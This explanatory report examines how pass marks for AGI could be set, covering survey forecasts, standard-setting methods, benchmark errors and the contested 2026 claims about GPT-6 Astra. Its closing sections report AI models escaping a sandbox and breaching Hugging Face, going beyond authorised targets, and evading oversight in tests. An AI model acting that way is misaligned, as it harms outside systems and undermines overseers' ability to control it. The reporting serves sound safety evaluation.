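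The gap between the dates for tasks and occupations appears in more than one edition of the survey. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that researchers in the 2016 edition put the 50% date for full automation of labour 122 years away, much later than their date for all tasks. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, gives the latest edition's dates as 2042 for tasks and 2098 for occupations. That edition came out in September 2026, but the 1,580 researchers in the analysis answered in December 2024. The date for tasks moved five years closer between the last two editions, much less than the 56-year gap between tasks and occupations in the latest one.

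Even the format of the answer affects the forecast. In the 2023 survey, people asked for the year matching a given probability put the 50% date for all tasks 17 years away, while those asked for the probability for a given year put it 34 years away. Grace and colleagues don't know which format is more accurate, so they gave both equal weight.

Saying that LEAP's experts expect AGI by 2050 overstates their confidence. In April and May 2026, they gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that AGI exists, and their median year of 2050 applies only if that happens. Combining the two figures gives roughly a 40% chance by 2050. The conditional forecast reaches 75% in 2065, so the overall chance would reach 50% only in the late 2050s. These combined estimates are rough because medians of separate answers don't combine exactly. The superforecasters also gave an 80% chance,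 with a median year of 2047.

The experts may also have slightly underestimated the pace of progress. They expected the longest 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 to be 3.4 hours. A preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes on METR's benchmark on May 8, while the survey was still open.

For comparison, the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the median forecast among participants in its previous survey was 2030 for the arrival of AI that is better than humans at every cognitive task. The table also includes Adam Khoja's forecast for the AGI score.

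| Forecast | What the AI must do | Date for a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Khoja, October 2025 | Score above 95% on the AGI definition | End of 2028 |
| AI Futures Project's participants | Beat humans at every cognitive task | 2030 |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Do every task better and more cheaply | 2042 |
| LEAP's experts, spring 2026 | Beat 90th-percentile professionals at non-physical work | 2050, if before 2100 |
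| AI researchers, December 2024 | Do every occupation better and more cheaply | 2098 |

Both the forecasters and the definitions differ, so wording can't explain all of this. The Grace surveys are much better evidence because both questions went to people from the same pool of researchers.

### Why 95 and not 100?

Hendrycks and colleagues write that a score of 100% signifies AGI, but Khoja's forecast and the prediction market on their definition are both for a score above 95%. Khoja and Hiscott give no reason for that mark, though a few are easy to think of.

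A mark of 100 would turn the average into a conjunctive rule, because a system that missed one point anywhere would fail. It could fail for not telling which of two musical notes was higher, or because an evaluator disliked its drawing of an elephant. A mark of 95 would allow a few such errors.

A pass mark above 95% also implicitly sets a minimum score for every ability. With ten equally weighted abilities, a system with perfect scores in nine needs more than 50% in the tenth to pass. If the mark were 90%, it would need only slightly more than zero. The higher mark therefore excludes a system that, like GPT-5, scores zero for long-term memory storage, however well it does elsewhere. But a system that missed only the four storage points for learned associations would score 96% and count as AGI under Khoja's mark, even though its users might have to repeat their instructions every day.

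Morris and colleagues hesitate to name a percentage of tasks. They expect the right one to be very high but probably not 100%, since individual people are also uneven and we still consider them generally intelligent. In a table of AGI definitions, *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) lists an earlier proposal by Gary Marcus with a much lower mark of three tasks out of five. One of the five is to work as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen, so a system without a body could pass with a mark of three but not with a mark of five.

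### How examiners set a pass mark

To set the pass mark on a licensing exam for nurses or accountants, someone has to judge how much knowledge is enough. Examiners can't work this out from the test alone, and they have developed several systematic methods for judging it.

In the Angoff method, named after the psychologist William Angoff, judges imagine a borderline candidate, someone only just good enough to pass. For each question, every judge estimates the probability that this person would answer correctly. The sum of the average estimates is the pass mark. In this invented example, three judges set a mark for office assistants on a test of five tasks:

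| Task | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply to a complaint | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Plan a trip within a budget | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Repair a spreadsheet | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Learn a booking system from its manual | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Follow an instruction from last week | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| **Total** | **3.85** | **3.50** | **3.60** | **3.65** |

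The borderline assistant would be expected to complete 3.65 of the five tasks, so the pass mark is 73%. A real test would have many more tasks, and the judges would usually discuss and revise their estimates.

The bookmark method uses a booklet of questions ordered by difficulty, based on how earlier candidates did. Each judge reads from the easiest question onwards and places a bookmark where the borderline candidate's chance of answering correctly drops below an agreed level, often two thirds. A statistical model then converts the bookmark's position into a score.

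In the contrasting-groups method, people sort real candidates whose work they know into those who are competent and those who aren't. All the candidates then take the test, and the examiners look for the score that best separates the two groups. If most competent candidates score above 70 and most of the others score below it, the pass mark would be about 70.

All three methods are hard to apply to AGI. The judges in the example have probably worked with assistants who were barely good enough, but nobody has knowingly worked with a minimally general system. Such systems may already exist, but the pass mark is meant to determine whether they do.

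Suppose the same judges set a mark for a minimally general AI and keep their estimates for the first four tasks. Judge 1 thinks a system that forgets last week's instruction can't be general, and stays at 0.95. Judge 2 isn't sure and says 0.50. Judge 3 thinks forgetting is a normal limitation of an otherwise general system, and says 0.05. Their average for this task drops from 0.90 to 0.50, and the pass mark drops from 73% to 65%. The average hides a disagreement about what AGI is. More judges would make the average more stable but wouldn't resolve the disagreement.

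The bookmark method relies on test items having a common order of difficulty. A system with GPT-5's uneven profile doesn't follow the human order, so there may be no sensible place for the bookmark. The contrasting-groups method would require someone to first sort AI systems into general and not general, and people who already agreed on that would have little need for the test.

People can judge a piece of work more reliably than an imagined system. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) draws on over 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers, covering more than 6,000 text-based tasks from US occupations. On tasks that take people around an hour and a half, models' success rate rose from about 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to more than 70% by the third quarter of 2025. If the trend continues, frontier models will do most text-based tasks at "minimally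 sufficient quality" with 88–97% success by 2030.

An experienced worker knows what an acceptable report looks like, so this standard is much easier to apply than "minimally general". But it doesn't specify what share of a system's work must be acceptable for the system to count as general. The range projected for 2030 includes values above and below both 90% and 95%, so whether that year's systems pass could depend on the share chosen.

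### How good are the human baselines?

Instead of imagining candidates, a designer could test real people and use their median score as the pass mark. The mark would then be only as reliable as the sample. In *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency*, Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) reviewed 115 human baselines from AI evaluations. They concluded that existing methods are neither rigorous enough nor documented well enough to compare people and AI reliably, even though developers often claim superhuman results.

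Small samples are one source of error. Suppose ten people take a test and average 80%, with a standard deviation of 15 points. The standard error of the average is then almost 5 points, so another ten people from the same population could easily average 75% or 85%. A system that scored 82% would be above the human level if that average were 75%, but below it if the average were 85%.

The human baselines for ARC-AGI-3 and METR's tasks leave out people who fail. This makes the human standard more demanding than one based on everyone who tried, and a larger sample won't remove the bias.

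Burnell and colleagues propose that people and AI systems work with the same tools, but Morris and colleagues point out that the right tools may depend on the task. For example, to decide whether a self-driving car is safe enough, it should be compared with drivers who have modern safety features, since those are the drivers it would replace. If accountants normally use AI, testing them without it is unrealistic, but letting them use it means comparing the system partly with other AI. LEAP uses 2025 performance as its baseline, which at least keeps the standard fixed, although many professionals were already using AI that year.

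### Passing and failing by luck

Even a perfectly chosen pass mark will produce some wrong verdicts. Suppose the mark is 90%, and a system's true accuracy, meaning its average over an unlimited supply of similar questions, is 88%. The system will pass a 100-question test about one time in three, and a 1,000-question test about 3% of the time. A system with a true accuracy of 92% should pass, but it will fail the 100-question test about 18% of the time.

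Repeated testing makes false passes more likely. If a developer tests three equally good versions of the 88% system on separate sets of 100 questions, the chance that at least one passes is about 70%, and the developer would probably publicize only a version that passed.

A conjunctive rule tends to produce the opposite error. If a system has a 95% chance of passing each of ten independent criteria, it will pass all ten only 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). For a 95% chance of passing all ten, it would need about a 99.5% chance on each. Failures in real systems may not be independent. If all ten failures always happened together, the chance of passing everything would be 95%, and if no two ever did, it would be 50%. A designer therefore needs to know how the failures are related to work out how strict the checklist is.

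A single impressive feat is also weak evidence of reliability. A robot that succeeds in assembling a model car 20% of the time has an 89% chance of at least one success in ten attempts (1 − 0.8¹⁰), so its makers could probably produce a genuine video of one. If the pass mark were eight successes in ten, the same robot would pass less than once in 10,000 tests, while a robot that succeeds 90% of the time would pass 93% of them.

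More questions can't correct every error, though. If a badly written prompt hides an ability, as Burnell and colleagues warn it can, a longer test will give a more precise score that is still too low.

### When the answer key is wrong

A system can also lose points for correct answers if the test contains errors. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema, Leang and colleagues, 2024) estimates that about 6.5% of the questions in the set built by Hendrycks and colleagues, which Metaculus uses in its strong question, contain an error, such as a wrong answer in the key or wording with no clear answer. A system that got everything right could therefore score as low as about 93.5%, only 3.5 points above Metaculus's mark of 90%.

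The errors are concentrated in some subjects. In virology, Gema and colleagues found problems in 57% of the questions they checked. If the answer key were wrong for even half of these, a perfect virologist would score about 71%. She would fail the 75% minimum per subject that Metaculus used to require, while a system that had memorised the faulty key would pass. This is a good reason to drop that minimum, or at least to repair the questions first, though Metaculus's reason for dropping it isn't known.

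Harder tests don't necessarily have fewer errors. In June 2026, Epoch AI revised FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems, to address errors in 42% of them. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems. At least 59.4% of those audited, about 82 problems or 16% of the whole set, had tests that reject correct solutions. If those tests rejected every correct solution except the one their writers had in mind, a programmer who had never seen the answers could score no more than about 84%. OpenAI also found that frontier models had seen some of the problems in training, so a score above 84% might reflect memorization more than skill.

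Auditing only the questions that models fail removes errors that lower the score but misses questions where the system and the answer key give the same wrong answer. This favours the system, so auditors should also check a random sample of the questions it passed, preferably before anyone sets the pass mark.

### Alternatives to a single mark

Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* quotes a 2024 interview in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he no longer thought of AGI as "a moment in time". Bands suit this view better than a single pass mark because a system can move from Emerging to Competent without anyone having to announce that AGI has arrived.

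But bands replace one pass mark with several, and each has to be justified. A system near a boundary can still fall on either side by luck. The top band is especially hard to verify because no sample includes every human, and Burnell and colleagues note that the uncertainty around even the best score in a sample is difficult to quantify. Breadth may need bands too. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object to how Morris and colleagues treat systems as either narrow or general, and propose five degrees of generality instead. Combining these with five levels of performance would make 25 categories, which would be informative for researchers but awkward for a law or a forecasting question.

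A simpler kind of band is an "undecided" zone around the mark. The evaluator could declare a pass only when a system with a true accuracy of exactly 90% would get the observed score or higher less than 5% of the time. This would require a score of 96% on 100 questions, or about 92% on 1,000. The rule makes false passes rare, but some systems with a true accuracy above 90% will need a longer test to pass.

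A designer can stop strengths from hiding serious weaknesses by requiring both an average score and a minimum score for each ability. For example, requiring an average of 90% with no ability below 70% would exclude a system that has no memory but does very well elsewhere, without requiring excellence in every ability. But each extra minimum gives a system another chance to fail by bad luck and makes the result depend more on which abilities are listed. Setting the minimums well below the required average makes unlucky failures less likely but lets larger weaknesses through.

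Reliability requirements keep a system from passing on feats that work only occasionally. The difference between the 50% and 80% time horizons shows how much these requirements can matter. Morris and colleagues similarly argue that a model that writes code or does mathematics unreliably isn't yet good enough for its generality to count. The drawback is mostly the money and time that repeated tests take. At the price of Astra's high-effort run on ARC-AGI-3, ten repetitions would cost about $188,000, and robot tests need someone to tidy up after each attempt.

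Whatever form the mark takes, the designer can set it before seeing any results. The AI Futures Project similarly collects forecasts in advance and compares them with what happened. Setting a pass mark early prevents a company from lowering it to fit its new model, and sceptics from raising it once a system has passed. The drawback is that faults are often found only after systems take the test. Evaluators then have to choose between keeping a mark they know is wrong and changing it under suspicion. They can reduce this problem by writing the correction procedure in advance and having corrections made by people who don't know which systems would benefit.

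Fixed marks also conflict with a "living benchmark". Morris and colleagues want testers to keep adding tasks, since no list can cover everything a general system should be able to do. If the new tasks are harder, a pass mark of 90% becomes harder to reach. They also say that a system isn't an AGI at a given level if testers can find tasks that people can typically do and it can't. Under that rule, a sceptic could reopen the verdict at any time by finding new failures. That is sensible for research, but a forecasting platform eventually has to close the question.

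## What passing a test would and would not show

In September 2026, two executives announced that AGI had arrived, but neither named a test or a pass mark. Other people judged the same model, GPT-6 Astra, by their own standards and reached very different conclusions.

### Two announcements

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, presented Astra to reporters on September 3. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), he said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded shortly before the launch, he expected AI to cross "most people's AGI threshold" but was less sure whether the previous model, Astra or the next one would do it. He didn't say where that threshold was. He also conceded that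 OpenAI had once expected a moment when everyone would agree that AGI had arrived, and that this hadn't happened.

Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* points out that OpenAI's launch materials contain no formal claim of AGI. OpenAI's Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically ...". Most of the desktop and office suites in OpenAI's table have no human baseline, so they can't show whether Astra meets this definition. A lot of valuable work also requires a body. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that OpenAI's own definitions "expose serious flaws" in the claims about Astra.

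Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, put it more bluntly, writing on X on September 6 that "AGI has arrived". In the same post, he mentioned that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips (The Next Web [TNW], 2026). He was replying to the head of Crusoe, the company that built OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas, who had called the town "the birthplace of AGI". Both men's companies do business with OpenAI, so neither is an independent judge.

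Kahn (2026), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'*, reports that Huang also said in March that AGI "has already been achieved". His test then was whether an AI could build a company worth $1 billion. If AGI already existed in March, it could hardly arrive in September unless he had changed the standard, and his September post didn't state a standard.

### Tests that Astra took and tests that it didn't

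The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (September 10, 2026) compares Astra's results with tests that researchers have proposed over several decades. The society, which runs a conference and a journal on AGI, notes that neither Brockman nor Huang gave a definition, test or threshold, and that the field has no generally accepted test. Diario TI's *¿Es GPT-6 Astra una AGI?* reports that the society distinguished four kinds of evidence: direct tests of Astra, results from earlier systems, estimates, and abilities for which it found no comparable test.

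ARC-AGI-3 provides the best direct evidence, because ARC Prize ran the test itself. Many of the other figures come from OpenAI, such as 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests command-line work. The society also lists 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions that Astra answered using tools.

The evidence on two of the best-known proposals, Alan Turing's imitation game (the original Turing test) and the Lovelace Test, comes from earlier GPT models. A system passes the Lovelace Test by producing something that its designers can't explain from the way they built it. The older results are still relevant because a newer model is usually at least as capable as its predecessor, although its developer may have made it less willing to pose as a person.

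Several older proposed tests require a robot. In the Wozniak Coffee Test, a machine has to make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen, and in the Robot Student Test it has to earn a university degree. The society's direct results for Astra cover reasoning, computer use, science and professional work, but not robots. The household tasks that Larchenko's team gave Astra are the closest to these tests, but they took place in a simulator. The Nilsson Employment Test would have a system do paid jobs. Office test suites include some tasks from such jobs, but Astra could do well on many of them and still be unable to do the whole job.

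If nobody has run a test on Astra, an evaluator may not be able to declare a pass, but the missing result isn't a failure and doesn't justify concluding that Astra isn't AGI.

The society also warns against crediting Astra with another system's work. Within days of the announcements, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, an open question about the equations of fluid flow. A more capable internal model had produced the proof, and Astra helped formalise and check it. Metaculus's requirement of a single "unified" system addresses this risk, since a company's best results may come from several models. According to Diario TI, the society concluded that the published evidence didn't yet establish that Astra was AGI.

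### The same results, different verdicts

When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that saturating the benchmark would not be "proof of achieving AGI", and it kept to this after Astra scored 99.9% with the provider's harness. Co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet", TNW reports. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and ARC-AGI-3's games cover only a small part of that.

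Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 10% chance that a new system is general, by whatever definition she uses. She expects 95% of general systems to pass a certain test, and half of all other systems to pass it too. Out of 1,000 such cases, 95 general systems and 450 others would pass. A pass therefore raises the chance that the system is general only from 10% to 17% (95 / 545), while a failure lowers it to about 1%. If 5% of the other systems would pass instead of half, a pass would raise the chance from 10% to 68%.

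How much a pass shows depends heavily on how easily a system could pass without being general. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* gives the example of Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to people's nonverbal cues. Astra's result is much better evidence than the horse's, because ARC Prize keeps the games private and Astra had to discover their rules. But a system could still be excellent at small games with fixed rules and poor at work whose goal keeps changing.

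Forrester used the same result to support a pass. Its criteria, published in August 2025, are self-learning, collaboration and tool-building, and it expects AGI to arrive in four stages, from "competent" to perhaps superintelligent. Forrester considers Astra barely past the mark on two of the three criteria and places it in the "competent" stage. Forrester deserves some credit for setting the criteria a year in advance. But a system at this stage only has to work effectively "within a specific domain under close supervision", which many people wouldn't call general.

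The evidence for tool-building also comes from a different set-up. Forrester cites Astra's 62.7% on the standard harness, then mentions that Astra wrote its own software libraries while playing. ARC Prize saw this behaviour in separate runs with a third harness, PRO-LONG, which let Astra run code. The human testers had no such tool, so ARC Prize attributes those results to the model and its tools together. Forrester's first stage also includes interrelated tasks that last for days, but its assessment doesn't cite a result from a task that long.

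Gary Marcus judges Astra by the ten tasks in his bet with Miles Brundage, of which an AI must manage eight. *On Progress Toward AGI*, a thread on Physics Forums, quotes him as writing in reaction to the launch that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of them. On September 6 he estimated that Astra might meet one or two, according to Diario TI. These are his estimates, not results of a trial. Expansión's *La AGI ha llegado* (2026) reports that he thinks Astra also falls short of conventional definitions of AGI, despite its progress in areas such as programming.

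Forrester accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts because he helped to develop the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues and then "shifted the debate" to the ten tasks. But Marcus and Brundage made their bet on those tasks at the end of 2024, almost a year before that definition came out. Forrester's better point is that several of the tasks look more like superintelligence than AGI.

| Judge | Standard | Verdict on Astra |
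|---|---|---|
| Brockman | His own judgement | Probably AGI |
| Huang | None given | AGI |
| Forrester | Three capabilities, at the lowest of four stages | "Competent" AGI |
| ARC Prize | Learning any human skill as efficiently as people do | Not enough evidence |
| AGI Society | A range of proposed tests | Not enough evidence |
| Marcus | Eight of ten tasks | Not AGI |

Some other standards for AGI hardly depend on Astra's scores. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that AGI arrived with the first large language models, because people could ask them to do an open-ended range of things. Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, thinks today's machines don't qualify, partly because a truly intelligent system wouldn't need to learn from the entire internet. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales told Information Age he was very confident that someone would find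 something trivial that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't.

Some of the reported scores also changed. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, reports that OpenAI changed several figures after publishing its launch post. For example, Claude Fable 5.1's score on FrontierMath fell from 87.8% to 78%, which made Astra's lead look larger although Astra hadn't changed. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* mentions that a draft for journalists gave Astra 98.6% on ARC-AGI-3 instead of 99.9%. ARC Prize's table contains both figures, for maximum and high reasoning effort, so OpenAI probably just switched to the higher-scoring setting.

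### Why AGI may not be a milestone

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2025 that a declaration of AGI would matter much less than people expect. Commentators were already calling o3, which OpenAI released that spring, a kind of AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast AGI with the atomic bomb, which had unmistakably exploded and changed the world almost at once. They expect that AGI's arrival will be open to doubt and that its effects will not be so immediate.

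They start from the premise that no level of capability has special significance. If a more reliable version of o3 could find any web page and run any program it downloaded, it would play superhuman chess by downloading a chess engine, and it could plausibly satisfy some definitions of AGI. It would still fail at many real jobs and couldn't learn new skills from experience without further training. The disagreement over Astra supports this premise, since people who had seen the same scores couldn't agree on whether it was AGI.

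Their next premise is that economic effects depend on diffusion, the process by which people and firms adopt a technology. Companies have to develop products, train staff and reorganise work, and governments have to adapt laws. This took decades with electricity. Even in the Industrial Revolution, annual growth averaged below 3% and was remarkable mainly because it lasted. People also move to tasks that machines can't yet do, so a system that can do most of today's work wouldn't necessarily put most people out of a job.

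Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish capability from power. The harm a system can do depends on the access and authority people give it, as well as on its capability. They conclude that a company's declaration of AGI gives businesses and governments no reason to act, and that people could recognise AGI only in retrospect, by its effects.

Investors behaved roughly as this argument would predict. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, reports that they didn't care about Huang's announcement. This is weak evidence, though, because they had known Astra's scores for three days and so learned little new about the technology from his post.

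### What thresholds are good for

A line can be useful even if nothing special happens there. Drivers don't suddenly become dangerous at the legal alcohol limit, but the police couldn't enforce a law against being "rather drunk". If people need to coordinate, an arbitrary line that everyone knows in advance may be better than none. This answers the premise about special significance fairly well, but it doesn't apply when each speaker draws the line in a different place.

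The premise about diffusion is stronger for economic benefits than for harms. In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested escaped a sandbox, an enclosed computer environment, and breached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. No firm had to retrain staff or redesign products for this to happen. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that the models had too much access, which is a matter of power. But a developer needs to know what a model can do to decide how much access is too much, so a capability threshold can matter for safety before anyone adopts the system.

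Some obstacles to diffusion may also shrink. Brockman told Stratechery that AI systems used to need a custom connector for each program, whereas Astra can operate ordinary software through the screen. This would save companies some work, although he admits they would still need guardrails and oversight.

Forrester believes that even the general label should change what companies do. It advises clients to write "competent AGI" on the whiteboard and ask what they would do differently if a more independent kind of AGI arrived next year. The question is sensible, but companies could get more useful answers by asking it about "an agent that works alone for a week."

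### Do scores predict useful work?

A threshold is worth acting on only if passing it predicts something outside the test. Composite scores do this quite well for models that are far apart. Ho and colleagues' capability estimates closely match METR's time horizons, which is good evidence that a composite score measures something broader than its own benchmarks. But both measures come from collections of tests, so the match doesn't show that either predicts performance in paid work.

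Even a correlation that strong says little about two models with similar scores. Suppose that models' success at some paid job has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, and that a composite explains 85% of the variance. The typical prediction error is then 20 × √0.15, or about 7.7 points, and the error in the difference between two models is about 11 points. If the composite predicts a 25-point lead for one model, it will turn out worse than the other only about 1% of the time. If the predicted lead is 3 points, it will turn out worse about 39% of the time. (This assumes independent, normally distributed errors.)

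Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had similar overall scores but different results on individual tests. Epoch's index put Astra four points ahead, and Live Science reports that both scored 61 on the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, another benchmarking firm. Astra beat Sol on OSWorld 2.0 but ranked lower on GDPval-AA v2, a set of workplace tasks from 44 occupations, and did worse in tests of customer support, scientific programming and long documents. So Astra's near-perfect play in ARC Prize's games didn't come with an improvement in every kind of office work. However, one pair of models can't show how well any of these scores predicts performance at work in general.

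A component score can be a poor guide even to results on other tests with the same name. OpenAI's internal tests put Astra's hallucination rate at 4.2%, down from 12.2% for Sol, while Artificial Analysis found a drop from 92% to 51%. The two probably count different things. Both show an improvement, but only OpenAI's figure would meet a limit of 5%, which Hendrycks and colleagues set for another factual test.

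Low returns from AI at companies don't show whether the AI is weak or the firms are slow to adopt it. Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, cites 2025 research in which only a minority of firms reported meaningful returns from AI, and finds this hard to reconcile with general intelligence. But if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about diffusion, even a general system would bring most firms little at first. Some firms may also keep the older Sol even where Astra is better, because Astra costs about 75% more per task on general intelligence evaluations, according to Live Science.

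Researchers could learn more by recording the composite scores of many systems, giving them all the same paid jobs, and measuring how often clients who don't know which system did the work accept it. A pass mark could then come with a prediction, such as "systems above this score complete eight of ten jobs acceptably". None of the composites has a published prediction of this kind for its pass mark.

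### When a verdict has consequences

Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue once depended on when OpenAI reached AGI. In October 2025, the two companies agreed that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI, and that Microsoft would receive its share until the panel did so. OpenAI therefore stood to gain from an early verdict and Microsoft from a late one, which is a good reason to leave the decision to an independent panel. But without an agreed test, the experts could disagree as Astra's judges did.

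The clause may no longer exist. Stratechery's interviewer told Brockman in September 2026 that the definition was "finally, I think, out of your Microsoft agreement", and Brockman didn't correct him. If the interviewer was right, Brockman could welcome the AGI era without starting a dispute over revenue.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets safety thresholds, including a "Critical" level for cybersecurity. A model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown vulnerabilities in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach it. In response, OpenAI slowed the release to add safety tests, limited the most powerful cyber capabilities to a small group of trusted testers, and made the public version refuse requests to do things such as write a working exploit. None of these steps required deciding whether Astra was AGI.

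A single success also counts for more here than it does with the model car. A robot that builds the car in one of five attempts isn't reliable enough for a factory, but an attacker needs only one of five attempts to work. Business Standard reports that Astra discovered and used two unknown flaws in the engine that runs web programs in Google's browser. Those two finds are stronger evidence that Astra is dangerous than two impressive feats would be that a system is generally competent.

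When a developer should act depends on how harmful each kind of mistake would be. If a false alarm does harm F and a missed danger does harm M, acting does less harm on average when the probability of danger is above F / (F + M). If a missed danger is nine times as harmful as a false alarm, the developer should act once the probability passes 10%. OpenAI slowed Astra's release when it had determined only that the model *could* reach the Critical level. Nobody can do this calculation for a label like AGI until they know what would follow from a wrong verdict.

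Safety thresholds also have weaknesses. OpenAI wrote the threshold, judged whether Astra had reached it and chose the response, so the process lacks the independence that Aguilera Briones asks for. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of building exploits, so the test can't measure how much more dangerous the next model is.

Knowing what a model can do doesn't show how it will behave, either. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI built an evaluation to see whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. Sol did so in 48% of cases without production safeguards, and Astra in none. If there were 100 cases, a score of zero would still be compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, which could mean many incidents across millions of tasks. OpenAI also acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor in tests of whether it could evade oversight. Later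 that month, the company abandoned the release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns.
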